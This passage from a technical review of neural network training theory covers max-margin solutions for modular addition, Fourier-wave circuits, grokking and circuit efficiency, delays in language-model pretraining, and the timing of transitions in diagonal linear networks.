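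The best neuron has a single frequency, with equal amplitudes in its three lists, because the gain from each frequency is a product of three amplitudes, while the norm limits the sum of their squares. Suppose a neuron uses one frequency, with amplitude 1 in each list, so that its gain is 1. If it divides the same sum of squares equally between two frequencies, each amplitude falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, so the total gain is 0.71. With $k$ frequencies, the total gain is $1/\sqrt{k}$.

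Morwani and colleagues combine such neurons using the identity $(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2 = 4xy$, which lets two squaring neurons compute a product. The expression $\cos\big(2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)/p\big)$ expands into four products of sines and cosines, so eight neurons can compute it for one frequency $\zeta$. Repeating this for every frequency takes $4(p-1)$ neurons, or 280 for $p = 71$. Up to a constant factor, the right answer then scores $(p-1)/2$ and every wrong answer scores $-1/2$. The wrong answers therefore tie on every input pair, which completes the certificate.

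The resulting theorem covers networks with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, and all $p^2$ pairs are in the training set. The largest possible margin is

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)}.$$

In any network that achieves the maximum margin, each active neuron has a single frequency across its three lists of weights, with aligned phases. Every frequency appears in at least one neuron, because an optimal network must score the right answer above every wrong one by the same gap. Such a score contains all the frequencies, and each neuron can supply only one.

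The theorem determines the mechanism, so the first of the four steps from an optimum to a checkpoint is complete for this network. It leaves some details open, such as how many neurons share a frequency and what phase each neuron has.

The same method works on two other kinds of task. In sparse parity, the network receives $n$ inputs of $\pm 1$ and must output the product of a particular $k$ of them. Max-margin networks give weight only to those $k$ inputs, and the same weight to each, up to sign. The second kind of task generalises modular addition to combining the elements of a group, such as the ways of shuffling five objects. Each neuron in a max-margin network uses a single irreducible representation, the counterpart of a frequency in modular addition. For shuffles of up to five objects, every irreducible representation except the trivial one appears in the optimum, but for some other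 groups only a subset does.

### How much better than a lookup table?

Morwani and colleagues also construct a network that classifies all the pairs correctly without any such structure. It is a lookup table with two neurons for each pair $(a, b)$. In both neurons, $u$ is 1 at $a$ and zero elsewhere, $v$ is $\pm 1$ at $b$, and $w$ is $\pm\tfrac14$ at the right answer. The two neurons' outputs add up to 1 on $(a, b)$ and cancel on every other pair.

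Its margin is easy to calculate. Rescaling the layers so that $u$, $v$ and $w$ have equal length leaves the scores unchanged and makes the norm as small as it can be. Each list then has length $s$ with $s^3 = \tfrac14$, and each neuron contributes $(3s^2)^{3/2} = 3\sqrt3/4$ to the cube of the norm. There are $2p^2$ neurons and every gap is 1, so the normalised margin is

$$\frac{1}{2p^2 \cdot 3\sqrt3/4} = \frac{2}{3\sqrt3\,p^2}.$$

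A network that uses just one frequency, built from the same eight neurons as before, also gets every sum right. But its margin is tiny, because with $p = 71$ the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/71) = 0.996$.

| Network for $p = 71$ | Neurons | Normalised margin | Optimum divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves, all 35 frequencies | 280 | $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1 |
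| Lookup table | 10,082 | $7.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 6.0 |
| Waves, one frequency | 8 | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 259 |

The factor of six comes almost entirely from spreading the budget across frequencies. A list with a single non-zero entry contains all frequencies equally, so a lookup neuron divides its budget among 35 of them and loses a factor of $\sqrt{35}$, or 5.9. The remaining 2 per cent goes into the constant component, which does not help. The network with only one frequency has a much smaller margin than the lookup table, even though it consists of ideal neurons, because a large margin also requires frequencies that complement one another. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses only five key frequencies, so it would not meet this part of the theorem, which in any case does not cover transformers.

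Morwani and colleagues write that solutions like the lookup table "have lower margin and thus are not reached by training". The margin calculation alone doesn't justify that conclusion. It explains why the final network uses waves if training ends at the optimum, but it doesn't rule out that the network passes through something like a lookup table on the way, or predict how long it would stay there.

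### The experiments, and how long they really ran

Morwani and colleagues trained networks of 500 neurons on addition modulo 71 for 40,000 steps, with a penalty of strength $10^{-4}$. With the squared activation and the $L_{2,3}$ penalty, the normalised margin rose towards the predicted maximum. At the start, the share of power in the strongest frequency of each neuron's input weights varied randomly between neurons. By the end, almost all the power was in that one frequency. Every frequency was present, each in roughly the same number of neurons. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency's share was typically around 0.9, so those neurons came close to using a single frequency. The proof does not cover ReLU, but this result is fairly good evidence that its conclusion is nearly right there too.

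Morwani and colleagues started the learning rate at 0.05 and doubled it every 1,000 steps until step 10,000, when it reached 51.2. They did this to speed up the end of training, because the gradient shrinks exponentially. Logistic regression converges slowly for the same reason. The learning rates over all the steps sum to about 1.6 million, compared with 2,000 for a run of the same length at a constant 0.05. If the large steps followed roughly the same path as small ones, training at the original rate would have needed about 32 million steps to get as far.

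The experiment matches the theory, but the researchers deliberately pushed the training run towards the limit because they were testing a theorem about that limit. An ordinary run that stopped at step 40,000 with a constant learning rate might look quite different, and the theorem can't be used to predict how.

### What the theorem assumes

The most restrictive assumption is that the training set contains all $p^2$ pairs. This leaves no unseen sums on which to test generalisation, so grokking cannot occur.

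Leaving out some pairs can also change which solution is best. A lookup table only has to store the pairs in the training set, so its margin with $n$ pairs is $2/(3\sqrt3\,n)$, which grows as the set shrinks. The network with all 35 frequencies has the same gap on every pair, so its margin stays at $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$. For $p = 71$, the lookup table has the larger margin when $n$ is below about 834, or 17 per cent of the pairs, provided the network is wide enough to hold the table. The network in the theorem is then no longer optimal for the training set. Even with more pairs, some solution other than the lookup table might have a larger margin. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it relies on a symmetry that is lost as soon as any pairs are missing.

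The theorem also describes a *global* minimiser, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to find. Wei and colleagues proved that a form of noisy gradient descent gets close to the global minimum of a penalised loss in a polynomial number of steps. Their result is for networks with infinitely many neurons, and they leave finite networks to future work. The noise amounts to restarting a very small fraction of the neurons at every step. The result also requires that doubling a neuron's weights multiply its output by four, whereas here the factor is eight. For training without a penalty, Morwani and colleagues cite a proof by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li (2019) that, once the loss is low enough, the direction of the weights tends to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum of the margin. Such a point need not be the global maximum.

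Whether the penalty vanishes, on the other hand, matters little for this task. For parameters of size $N$, the average gap cannot exceed $\gamma^* N^3$. For a given average gap, the cross-entropy loss used in the experiments is lowest when all the gaps are equal, because it is a convex function of them. A max-margin network reaches the maximum average gap and has equal gaps at any $N$. So if the penalty is on the $L_{2,3}$ norm, the best parameters are either all zero or exactly a max-margin solution, and the penalty's strength determines only their size. This may be why a fixed penalty of $10^{-4}$ was good enough in the experiments.

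The trained networks had 500 neurons, so they also met the required width of 280. In a network with fewer than 280, $\gamma^*$ is still an upper limit on the margin, but the network may not be able to reach it.

### Deriving the waves from training

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 start from the equations of gradient descent and try to show that waves form during training. They can therefore address when the waves appear, at least in the early stages.

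He and colleagues study nearly the same network, except that both inputs share one list of weights. If all the weights start very small, the network at first gives every answer almost the same probability. The equations then separate, so that each neuron, and each frequency within it, evolves independently. Let $\alpha$ be the amplitude of one frequency in a neuron's input weights, $\beta$ its amplitude in the output weights, and $D$ the misalignment of the phases, which here is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Then approximately

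$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

while $D$ moves towards zero. Frequencies grow faster when they are better aligned, and they align faster when they are larger.

As a result, frequencies compete within each neuron. If the phases are already aligned and $\alpha = \sqrt2\,\beta$, the equations reduce to $d\beta/dt = 2p\beta^2$, so a frequency's relative growth rate is proportional to its amplitude. Suppose one frequency starts at amplitude 1 and another at 0.8, in some small unit. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 2.9. When the first reaches 100, the second is only at 3.8, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to 26. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights decide which frequency wins. For frequencies that start at equal amplitudes, they prove that the best-aligned one wins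 after a time of order at most $\log p/(p\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the starting scale, so a smaller starting scale means a longer competition.

They also link early training to the max-margin proof. While the weights are small, reducing the cross-entropy loss is approximately the same as increasing the average gap between the output for the right answer and the mean output over all answers. This gap is essentially the quantity that the best single neuron maximises in the proof of Morwani and colleagues. Gradient descent therefore favours single frequencies from the beginning of training, long before the margin nears its maximum. This matches the optimum because both the early dynamics and the optimum depend on the same product of three amplitudes.

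But the link covers only the average gap. The margin depends on the worst gap, and making all the gaps equal requires neurons to work in combination, which the equations leave out. The two accounts also differ on why every frequency appears. In the max-margin proof, the margin would be smaller if any frequency were missing, while in the race, so many neurons draw at random that every frequency is likely to be drawn. If 500 neurons each picked one of 35 frequencies with equal probability, the chance of missing any would be about 1 in 50,000. Both accounts predict the roughly even spread that Morwani and colleagues observed, so we can't tell from their experiment which one is responsible.

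Sharing the input weights also changes the solution. When every frequency is equally represented and the phases are evenly spread, as He and colleagues observe in wide networks, the scores have unwanted peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. The network still uses waves and picks the right answer, but the wrong answers no longer tie, so the equal gaps in the theorem are lost. He and colleagues also swapped the activation of a trained ReLU network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the square or the absolute value, and fell to about 4 per cent with the cube. This suggests that the ReLU network relies on the same even-powered part of the activation as the squaring network.

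A network need not learn all the frequencies at once. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) trains a squaring network on addition modulo 20, using a different encoding of the numbers that combines three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learns the waves one at a time, strongest first, with plateaus in between. If training stopped on one of these plateaus, the network would be made of waves, but some would be missing. Morwani and colleagues use bare labels, which contain all frequencies equally, so the encoding cannot determine the order in which the network learns them.

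Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that splitting the weights into waves at the start of an analysis assumes that waves are the right thing to look for, and they begin with the training data instead. For a fixed $a$, each $b$ has the answer $b + a$, so the table that matches $b$ to answers is a shift by $a$. These shifts determine the leading terms of the gradient when the weights are small. All shifts have the same eigenvectors, the lists of numbers that a shift only multiplies by a constant, and these are the Fourier waves. The waves can therefore be derived from the statistics of the task before any network is trained. Wang and colleagues report that the same method correctly predicted the frequencies for another operation, XOR.

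The analysis also allows for missing pairs and wrong labels, which the max-margin theorem does not. On average, the force that drives the waves is unchanged except that it is multiplied by the share of correct labels. A single run also has a random error. For an activation with a linear part, the bound on this error allows it to exceed the driving force when the weights are tiny, so the result doesn't guarantee that waves will dominate from the start.

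Weight decay acts as a threshold in their analysis. For a wave with aligned phases and equal amplitudes $s$ in the three lists, the equation becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = C s^2 - \lambda s,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The wave grows only if it starts above $\lambda/C$, and otherwise shrinks to nothing. A strong penalty or a very small start can therefore leave the network stuck at zero even when the global minimum is a network of waves.

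In the experiments, 80 per cent of the pairs were in the training set and 10 per cent of the training labels were random. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were each close to a single frequency. The outcome depended heavily on the strength of the weight decay. At $10^{-3}$, training did not converge. At $5 \times 10^{-4}$, the network got the held-out sums right and did not fit the random labels. At $10^{-4}$, it got the held-out sums right but also memorised the random labels. Without weight decay, it fitted every training label, including the random ones, and got none of the held-out sums right.

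## Grokking: the memorising phase that the optimum does not contain

The max-margin theorem for modular addition applies only when the training set contains every pair of numbers. When researchers hold some pairs back, a network can fit the rest perfectly without learning to add, and it may spend most of its training in that state. Power, Burda and colleagues reported the first dramatic cases in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the possible equations for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly moved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Most of their other runs stopped at 100,000 steps. If this one had too, it would have looked like a failure to generalise.

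The delay grows steeply as the training set shrinks. In a task about shuffles of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in the training set, removing another one per cent of the table lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. Going from 30 to 25 per cent would therefore make it five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. For a few operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, no run generalised within the training budget even with 95 per cent of the table, and those runs don't show whether the network would have generalised with longer training.

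### Reading the algorithm from the finished network

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues looked inside a network during such a delay. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 113, using a training set of about 3,830 sums. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and set the learning rate to 0.001 and the weight decay to 1. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set.

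In the finished network, the embedding, the table that turns each number into 128 internal values, contained only six frequencies with non-negligible amplitude. The later parts of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sine and a cosine for each of the five, ten directions in all, reproduced the weights from the neurons to the scores with an error below 0.55 per cent. Along these directions, the neurons' activity closely followed the sines and cosines of $w_k(a+b)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so the network had already combined the two numbers by that point. The score of each answer $c$ was close to a weighted sum of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which all peak at the right answer.

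The five waves complement one another. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 of the highest score, but at frequency 35 it gets −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out.

The interventions are the best evidence. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they instead removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

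### Two measures of progress

Knowing the final algorithm, they could go back and look for it in earlier checkpoints. Take any checkpoint and compute its scores $z_c(a,b)$ for all 12,769 pairs. For each answer $c$, the scores form a table with 113 rows and columns, which one can write as a constant plus products of waves in $a$ and $b$. The part that belongs to the set $K$ of key frequencies is

$$F_c(a,b) = \sum_{k \in K}\; \sum_{g,h \in \{\cos,\sin\}} \beta_{k,g,h,c}\; g(w_k a)\, h(w_k b),$$

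with four products for each frequency, or twenty altogether. Each coefficient $\beta$ is four times the average, over all pairs, of $z_c(a,b)\,g(w_k a)\,h(w_k b)$. Let $m_c$ be the average of $z_c$ over all pairs.

The *restricted loss* is the cross-entropy loss of the scores $m_c + F_c$, which keep only the key frequencies. It is low if the rotation algorithm can do the task on its own. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs of the scores $z_c - F_c$, which remove only the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues expected memorised sums to be spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones would barely change the loss of a network that memorises but would greatly increase the loss of one that adds by rotation.

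Both measures depend on the end of the run, because the key frequencies come from the final weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, progress measures typically start from the completed mechanism. Nanda and colleagues mention an alternative that does not need the key frequencies, which is to compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest. This gives broadly similar curves, but it still requires knowing that the network uses waves. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies the same idea to a task whose rule is a fixed checkerboard on a 48 by 48 grid, so the decomposition does not require a finished network.

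### Three phases

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

Someone who studied only the checkpoint at epoch 1,000 would correctly report a memoriser, but that mechanism later disappears.

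At epoch 8,000, a researcher who checked only training and test accuracy would still conclude that the network memorises. But removing the key frequencies would now raise the training loss well above its earlier level, so the network has started to rely on rotation for sums that it previously only remembered. A researcher who ran only a Fourier analysis might conclude that the network adds, and miss that it still partly relies on memorisation.

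A checkpoint from epoch 12,000 would probably look like a noisy adder. The noise is left over from the memorised solution and has mostly gone by epoch 14,000. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only the key frequencies improved accuracy during training, so the network had learned a solution that could generalise before it had removed the memorised parts that interfered with it.

Four more runs from other random starts went through the same phases. All five finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The extra runs each settled on a different set of three or four key frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) used the same two measures on networks that combine the elements of a group. Test performance again improved during cleanup, after the restricted loss had begun to fall.

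*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple model of how a network can change a lot while its test accuracy stays flat. In the model, a generalising circuit adds $w_G$ to the score of the right answer on every input. A memorising circuit adds $w_M$ to the right answer on training inputs and to some wrong answer on all others. The right answer therefore leads by $w_G + w_M$ on training inputs, but on unseen inputs it scores higher than the wrong answer only if $w_G$ is larger than $w_M$. If $w_G$ rises steadily from 0 to 10 while $w_M$ falls steadily from 10 to 0, the lead on the training set stays at 10 throughout. Test accuracy is zero for the first half of this gradual change and then jumps to 100 per cent.

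The pattern is less clear in real networks. In one run that Varma and colleagues examined, the generalising part contributed more to the right answer than the memorising part by step 1,500, but test loss only began to fall at step 3,500. They warn that their method of separating the two parts tends to overestimate the generalising part.

### Why memorisation loses

Both circuits fit the training set. Varma and colleagues argue that training replaces one with the other because weight decay favours the circuit that produces large scores with small parameters, which they call the more *efficient* one. As with the margin, larger scores for the same parameter size mean a lower penalised loss.

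A memorising circuit needs more parameters for every example added to the training set, but a generalising circuit already gets the new example right and needs no more. Memorisation therefore becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while generalisation does not, and at some *critical dataset size* the two are equally efficient. For addition modulo 71, the margins of the lookup table and the wave network cross in the same way, at about 834 pairs.

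To find out what the optimum looks like, Varma and colleagues scale each circuit to produce the same scores on the training set and write $P_i$ for the parameter norm it then needs. If circuit $i$ has weight $w_i$, they take its norm to be $w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i$, where $\kappa$ plays the part of the number of layers. The objective is

$$L = L_{\text{train}}\Big(\sum_i w_i C_i\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i \big(w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i\big)^2 ,$$

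with $C_i$ for the scores of circuit $i$ and $\alpha$ for the strength of weight decay. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit takes all the weight. If $\kappa$ is below 2, every circuit keeps some, in proportion to $P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$. In their simulation $\kappa$ is 1.2 and the memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the other, so at the optimum the generalising circuit has eight times its weight. Even the exact optimum of this model retains a little memorisation.

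### Testing the critical size

The theory compares optima, but it also predicts how networks should behave during training. Varma and colleagues tested these predictions in 2023, mostly with one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113.

They first measured efficiency, meaning how small a parameter norm a network needs to produce a given score. They trained some networks on random labels, so that these could only memorise. To get networks that only generalised, they used large training sets and kept the networks in which waves made up more than 95 per cent of the scores. For a given score, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more data to store, while the norm of the generalising networks did not depend on the size of the training set. The results varied a lot between random starts, perhaps because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

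The more surprising prediction was that a network should unlearn addition if it loses enough of its training data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table until they got every sum right, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from near 100 per cent to near zero, which they call *ungrokking*. The networks saw no new examples, and training accuracy stayed perfect throughout. The theory also implies that the strength of weight decay should not affect this threshold, since weight decay penalises the parameters of both circuits alike. The test accuracy curves for different strengths nearly coincided on addition and on most of the nine other tasks they tried.

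Near the critical size, the theory allows either one winner or a lasting mixture. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs to look for mixtures, at least six ended with test accuracy that had risen late and stayed partial, a result called *semi-grokking*. Others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before changing. One run with 1,532 pairs reached 55 per cent at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs, long enough to appear converged, and then went to 100 per cent.

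These experiments also showed that the critical size depends on where training starts. Networks trained from scratch needed around 2,000 pairs to reach a test accuracy of about 70 per cent. Networks that had first learned the whole table still had that accuracy after further training on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. If the optimum alone decided the outcome, the starting point would make no difference. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an "oversimplified concept", because the start and course of training affect which circuits the network learns. They also report that, on the small training sets, networks that started from the full solution ended with a lower training loss than those that started at random. The networks that started at random had therefore not reached the optimum, either because they were stuck or because they needed more time.

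### What the efficiency argument leaves out

Circuit efficiency works well as an argument from the endpoint. It gives the direction in which a network should change once both circuits are present. It also correctly predicted that removing data would reverse the change, and very few explanations of trained networks have passed a test like that.

The optimum does not explain why memorisation comes first. Varma and colleagues need a third assumption, that the generalising circuit is slower to learn, and they build it into their simulation through the starting values. Each circuit's weight is the product of two trained numbers. The first starts at zero for both circuits, and the second starts at 1 for memorisation but at 0.005 for generalisation. The generalising circuit begins to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. When the second number starts at 1 for both circuits, test loss falls at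 once and there is no grokking, even though the optimum is the same.

Nanda and colleagues speculate that progress is slow at first because each part of an algorithm is of little use until the other parts work, so the gradient on each part is small. As one part improves, the gradients on the others grow, and progress accelerates. The product in the simulation behaves the same way, since the gradient on each factor is proportional to the other factor. But this explanation does not predict how many steps a given transformer will need. Varma and colleagues list as unexplained why generalising circuits are slow to develop and why the delay grows extremely fast as the training set shrinks. A formula for the time of the transition exists only for much simpler models, such as diagonal linear networks.

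In some settings, the size of the starting weights partly explains why generalisation is delayed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used the way training and test loss depend on weight size to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues describe the result as showing that very large starting weights let a network memorise quickly, but weight decay then takes a long time to shrink them to a size at which the network generalises. Varma and colleagues doubt that this explains the delay in modular addition, where the weights do not start out unusually large.

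Grokking without weight decay is a more serious gap. Power and colleagues saw it in a million-step run. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or another regulariser, and in a typical run without regularisation the excluded loss never rose, so the rotation circuit apparently did not begin to form. The two findings need not conflict, since Power and colleagues used a two-layer network and trained it for 25 times as long as Nanda and colleagues' main runs. Varma and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent has the same effect as weight decay, only more slowly. This is plausible given what happens in logistic regression, but they did not test it.

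Finite runs also make it hard to check whether the strength of weight decay is irrelevant. For addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues found that networks with a weight decay of 5 generalised, but networks with a weight decay of 1 did not. They think a small table can be memorised with little penalty, so the network needs stronger weight decay to generalise. If Varma and colleagues are right, the networks with a weight decay of 1 would also have generalised with longer training.

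### Later evidence on small networks

Work from 2026 mostly supports the role of weight decay in grokking, but adds conditions. He et al. (2026) trained two-layer networks on 75 per cent of the pairs and saw a memorising phase followed by two stages of generalisation. In the first stage, both weight decay and the pressure to fit the data shape the network. Weight decay pushes each neuron closer to a single frequency, and test loss drops sharply. In the second stage, weight decay dominates and slowly raises test accuracy to 100 per cent.

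*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, combining 84 learning rates with 90 strengths of weight decay. All the runs used the same 368 of the 529 pairs for training. Some networks memorised the training set, some grokked, some fitted the training set but later stopped fitting it, and some never fitted it. Weight decay was about ten times as strong in the example that stopped fitting the training set as in the example that grokked, so the claim that its strength does not matter can hold only within a range. In the example that ended in memorisation, the product of learning rate and weight decay, which sets how fast the weights shrink, was about a tenth of its value in the example that grokked. That network may have been moving more slowly towards the same solution.

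Whether a network groks also depends on the learning rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares several rules on modular addition, where ordinary backpropagation led to grokking. Feedback alignment, which sends the error signal back through fixed random weights, and sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient, both fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. The paper's explanation is consistent with the weight-decay account. Once a network fits its data, weight decay removes weight that isn't needed to produce the training outputs, but a learning signal that is not the gradient of the loss can hold that excess weight in place. The amount of excess weight at the end of training separated the networks that grokked from those that did not, with no overlap across nine configurations with three random starts each. If efficiency alone determined the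 outcome, all of these rules would lead to the same solution.

### Delays in language-model pre-training

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) expresses a hope that grokking has raised among people who build language models. High-quality human text is running out, but training a model for much longer on the same text might take it from memorisation to understanding.

The main evidence from a model of practical size is in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* by Li, Fan and Zhou (2025). They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on roughly one pass through its data. They counted a training text as memorised from the checkpoint at which the model's loss on that text became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmark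 questions about mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

They report "local" grokking, in which the loss on one group of texts levels off and accuracy on a related group of questions rises later, with longer delays for harder material. They found no moment at which the whole model switched from memorising to generalising. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, and the routes of different texts became more alike while the loss was flat. The similarity of routes tracked benchmark results after fine-tuning, so it may well be a useful monitor.

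This may well be a different phenomenon. In modular addition, the training and test sums come from one table, and the network answers them with two competing mechanisms. Li and colleagues compare loss on web text with accuracy on benchmark questions. These are different tasks, and a model could easily improve at one before the other without any such competition. Low loss on a text is also weak evidence of memorisation when the model has seen the text at most once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that loss can settle before the model has reached a given text, and that earlier work might have called this generalisation.

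Another difficulty is that each group consists of questions that the model began to answer consistently at about the same checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to rise around then, whatever the cause. The sharpness of the rise is therefore not informative, but the delay after the matching texts settle still is. Li and colleagues did check that the later changes in routing persisted when they changed their thresholds for memorisation.

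When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with new examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, in sudden drops. When they limited it to 700 examples, a gap appeared between the two losses and the network grokked. A language model trained on each text only once is much closer to the transformer that got new examples at every step. It may still gain abilities suddenly, but a sudden improvement is grokking only if the model had first fitted the same kind of data in a way that did not generalise.

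Varma and colleagues expect the ideas of circuits and efficiency to carry over to realistic models, but not the sharp transition. The sharpness depends on having only two kinds of circuit, which differ greatly in learning speed and efficiency, whereas language involves many kinds, from spelling to arithmetic. Their theory also implies that training for longer on the same text will eventually make a network generalise only if the dataset is above the critical size. Below that size, memorisation is the more efficient solution, and weight decay will keep the network there however long it trains.

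## Diagonal linear networks: a proof of when one solution replaces another

The circuit-efficiency argument gives the direction in which a grokking network should change, but not the time at which it will. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, derived a time for networks that start with large weights and train with slight weight decay. If $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay, the change comes at about

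$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha .$$

Before then, the network is in the kernel regime and classifies like a linear model on features fixed at the start of training. Soon afterwards, it reaches a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin the network can achieve. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Both solutions are simple to describe in diagonal linear networks, where each weight of a linear classifier is a difference of two squared parameters.

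### The weights shrink before they turn

The theorem covers smooth networks in which multiplying all the parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. For a diagonal network of depth 2, $L$ is 2. Training starts from $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed vector for which the network outputs zero on every input. The parameters then follow gradient flow on the exponential loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$.

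When the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the training data. The gradient of the loss is then small, and weight decay shrinks all the weights at nearly the same rate:

$$\theta(t) \approx \alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta .$$

This is the key step. Earlier analyses of the kernel regime assumed that the weights stay close to their starting values. Lyu and colleagues allow them to lose most of their length, as long as their direction barely moves. The output is then approximately

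$$f(\theta(t);x) \approx \big(\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\big)^L\,\big\langle \nabla f(\bar\theta;x),\,\delta(t)\big\rangle, \qquad \delta(t) = \frac{e^{\lambda t}}{\alpha}\theta(t) - \bar\theta .$$

The gradient $\nabla f(\bar\theta;x)$ stays the same throughout training, so its entries act as features, and $\delta$ contains the weights of a linear classifier on them. While the factor in front is large, a small $\delta$ is enough to fit the data. With $\alpha = 100$ and $L = 2$, the factor is 10,000 at the start and 100 halfway to the predicted time. At $t = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$ it is 1, and the network can only keep fitting the data if its parameters change direction substantially, which also changes the features and ends the kernel regime.

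For a diagonal network with a single training example, one can solve the equations almost completely. For the example $(1, 2)$ from the section on logistic regression, where $w_1/w_2$ is 0.5 in the kernel solution and 0 in the rich one, gradient flow gives

$$w_1 = 2\big(\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\big)^2 \sinh a, \qquad w_2 = 2\big(\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\big)^2 \sinh 2a,$$

where $a$ rises from zero. These are the formulas for training without weight decay, except that $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ replaces $\alpha$. Weight decay therefore has the same effect as gradually reducing the starting scale during training. With $\alpha = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the predicted time is about 4,600.

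| Time $t$ | Effective scale $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ | $w_1/w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 4,100 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| 4,600 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 5,100 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 5,800 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 6,900 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A network with the same starting scale but no weight decay would reach a ratio of 0.05 only when its loss had fallen to about $10^{-3{,}540{,}000}$, whereas the network with weight decay reaches that ratio at a loss of about 0.00025.

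In this example, the ratio takes about $2.8/\lambda$ to fall from 0.47 to 0.05, however large $\alpha$ is. Lyu and colleagues call this transition sharp, but it is short only relative to a long wait beforehand, which lasts $\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$. For $\alpha = 100$, the transition takes more than half as long as the wait, and $\alpha$ would have to be around $10^{120}$ for it to take a hundredth as long. Test accuracy can change more suddenly than the weights, because it depends only on which side of the decision boundary each example falls on.

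The formula also predicts how the wait scales better than it predicts when the change happens in a particular run. Making $\bar\theta$ ten times longer and $\alpha$ ten times smaller leaves the network unchanged but lowers the predicted time by $2.3/\lambda$. This difference doesn't affect the theorem, which lets $\alpha$ go to infinity, but it can matter a lot in a real run.

### What the theorem leaves open

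The first-order conditions are called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. They do not guarantee a global optimum, but Lyu and colleagues use them because gradient flow relies only on first-order information and can easily get stuck at a local optimum.

For the diagonal network, the global optimum is the linear classifier with the largest $\ell_1$ margin. Lyu and colleagues prove only that the late solution satisfies the KKT conditions, though they think a proof of global optimality may be possible. The early solution is the classifier with the largest $\ell_2$ margin, which is unique.

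For any fixed $c > 0$, the theorem guarantees that the direction of the weights is close to a KKT point at some moment between $\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$ and $\tfrac{1+c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$. It doesn't guarantee that this late solution lasts, so explaining a much later checkpoint also requires evidence that the direction stayed close to that point.

### The later solution can be better or worse

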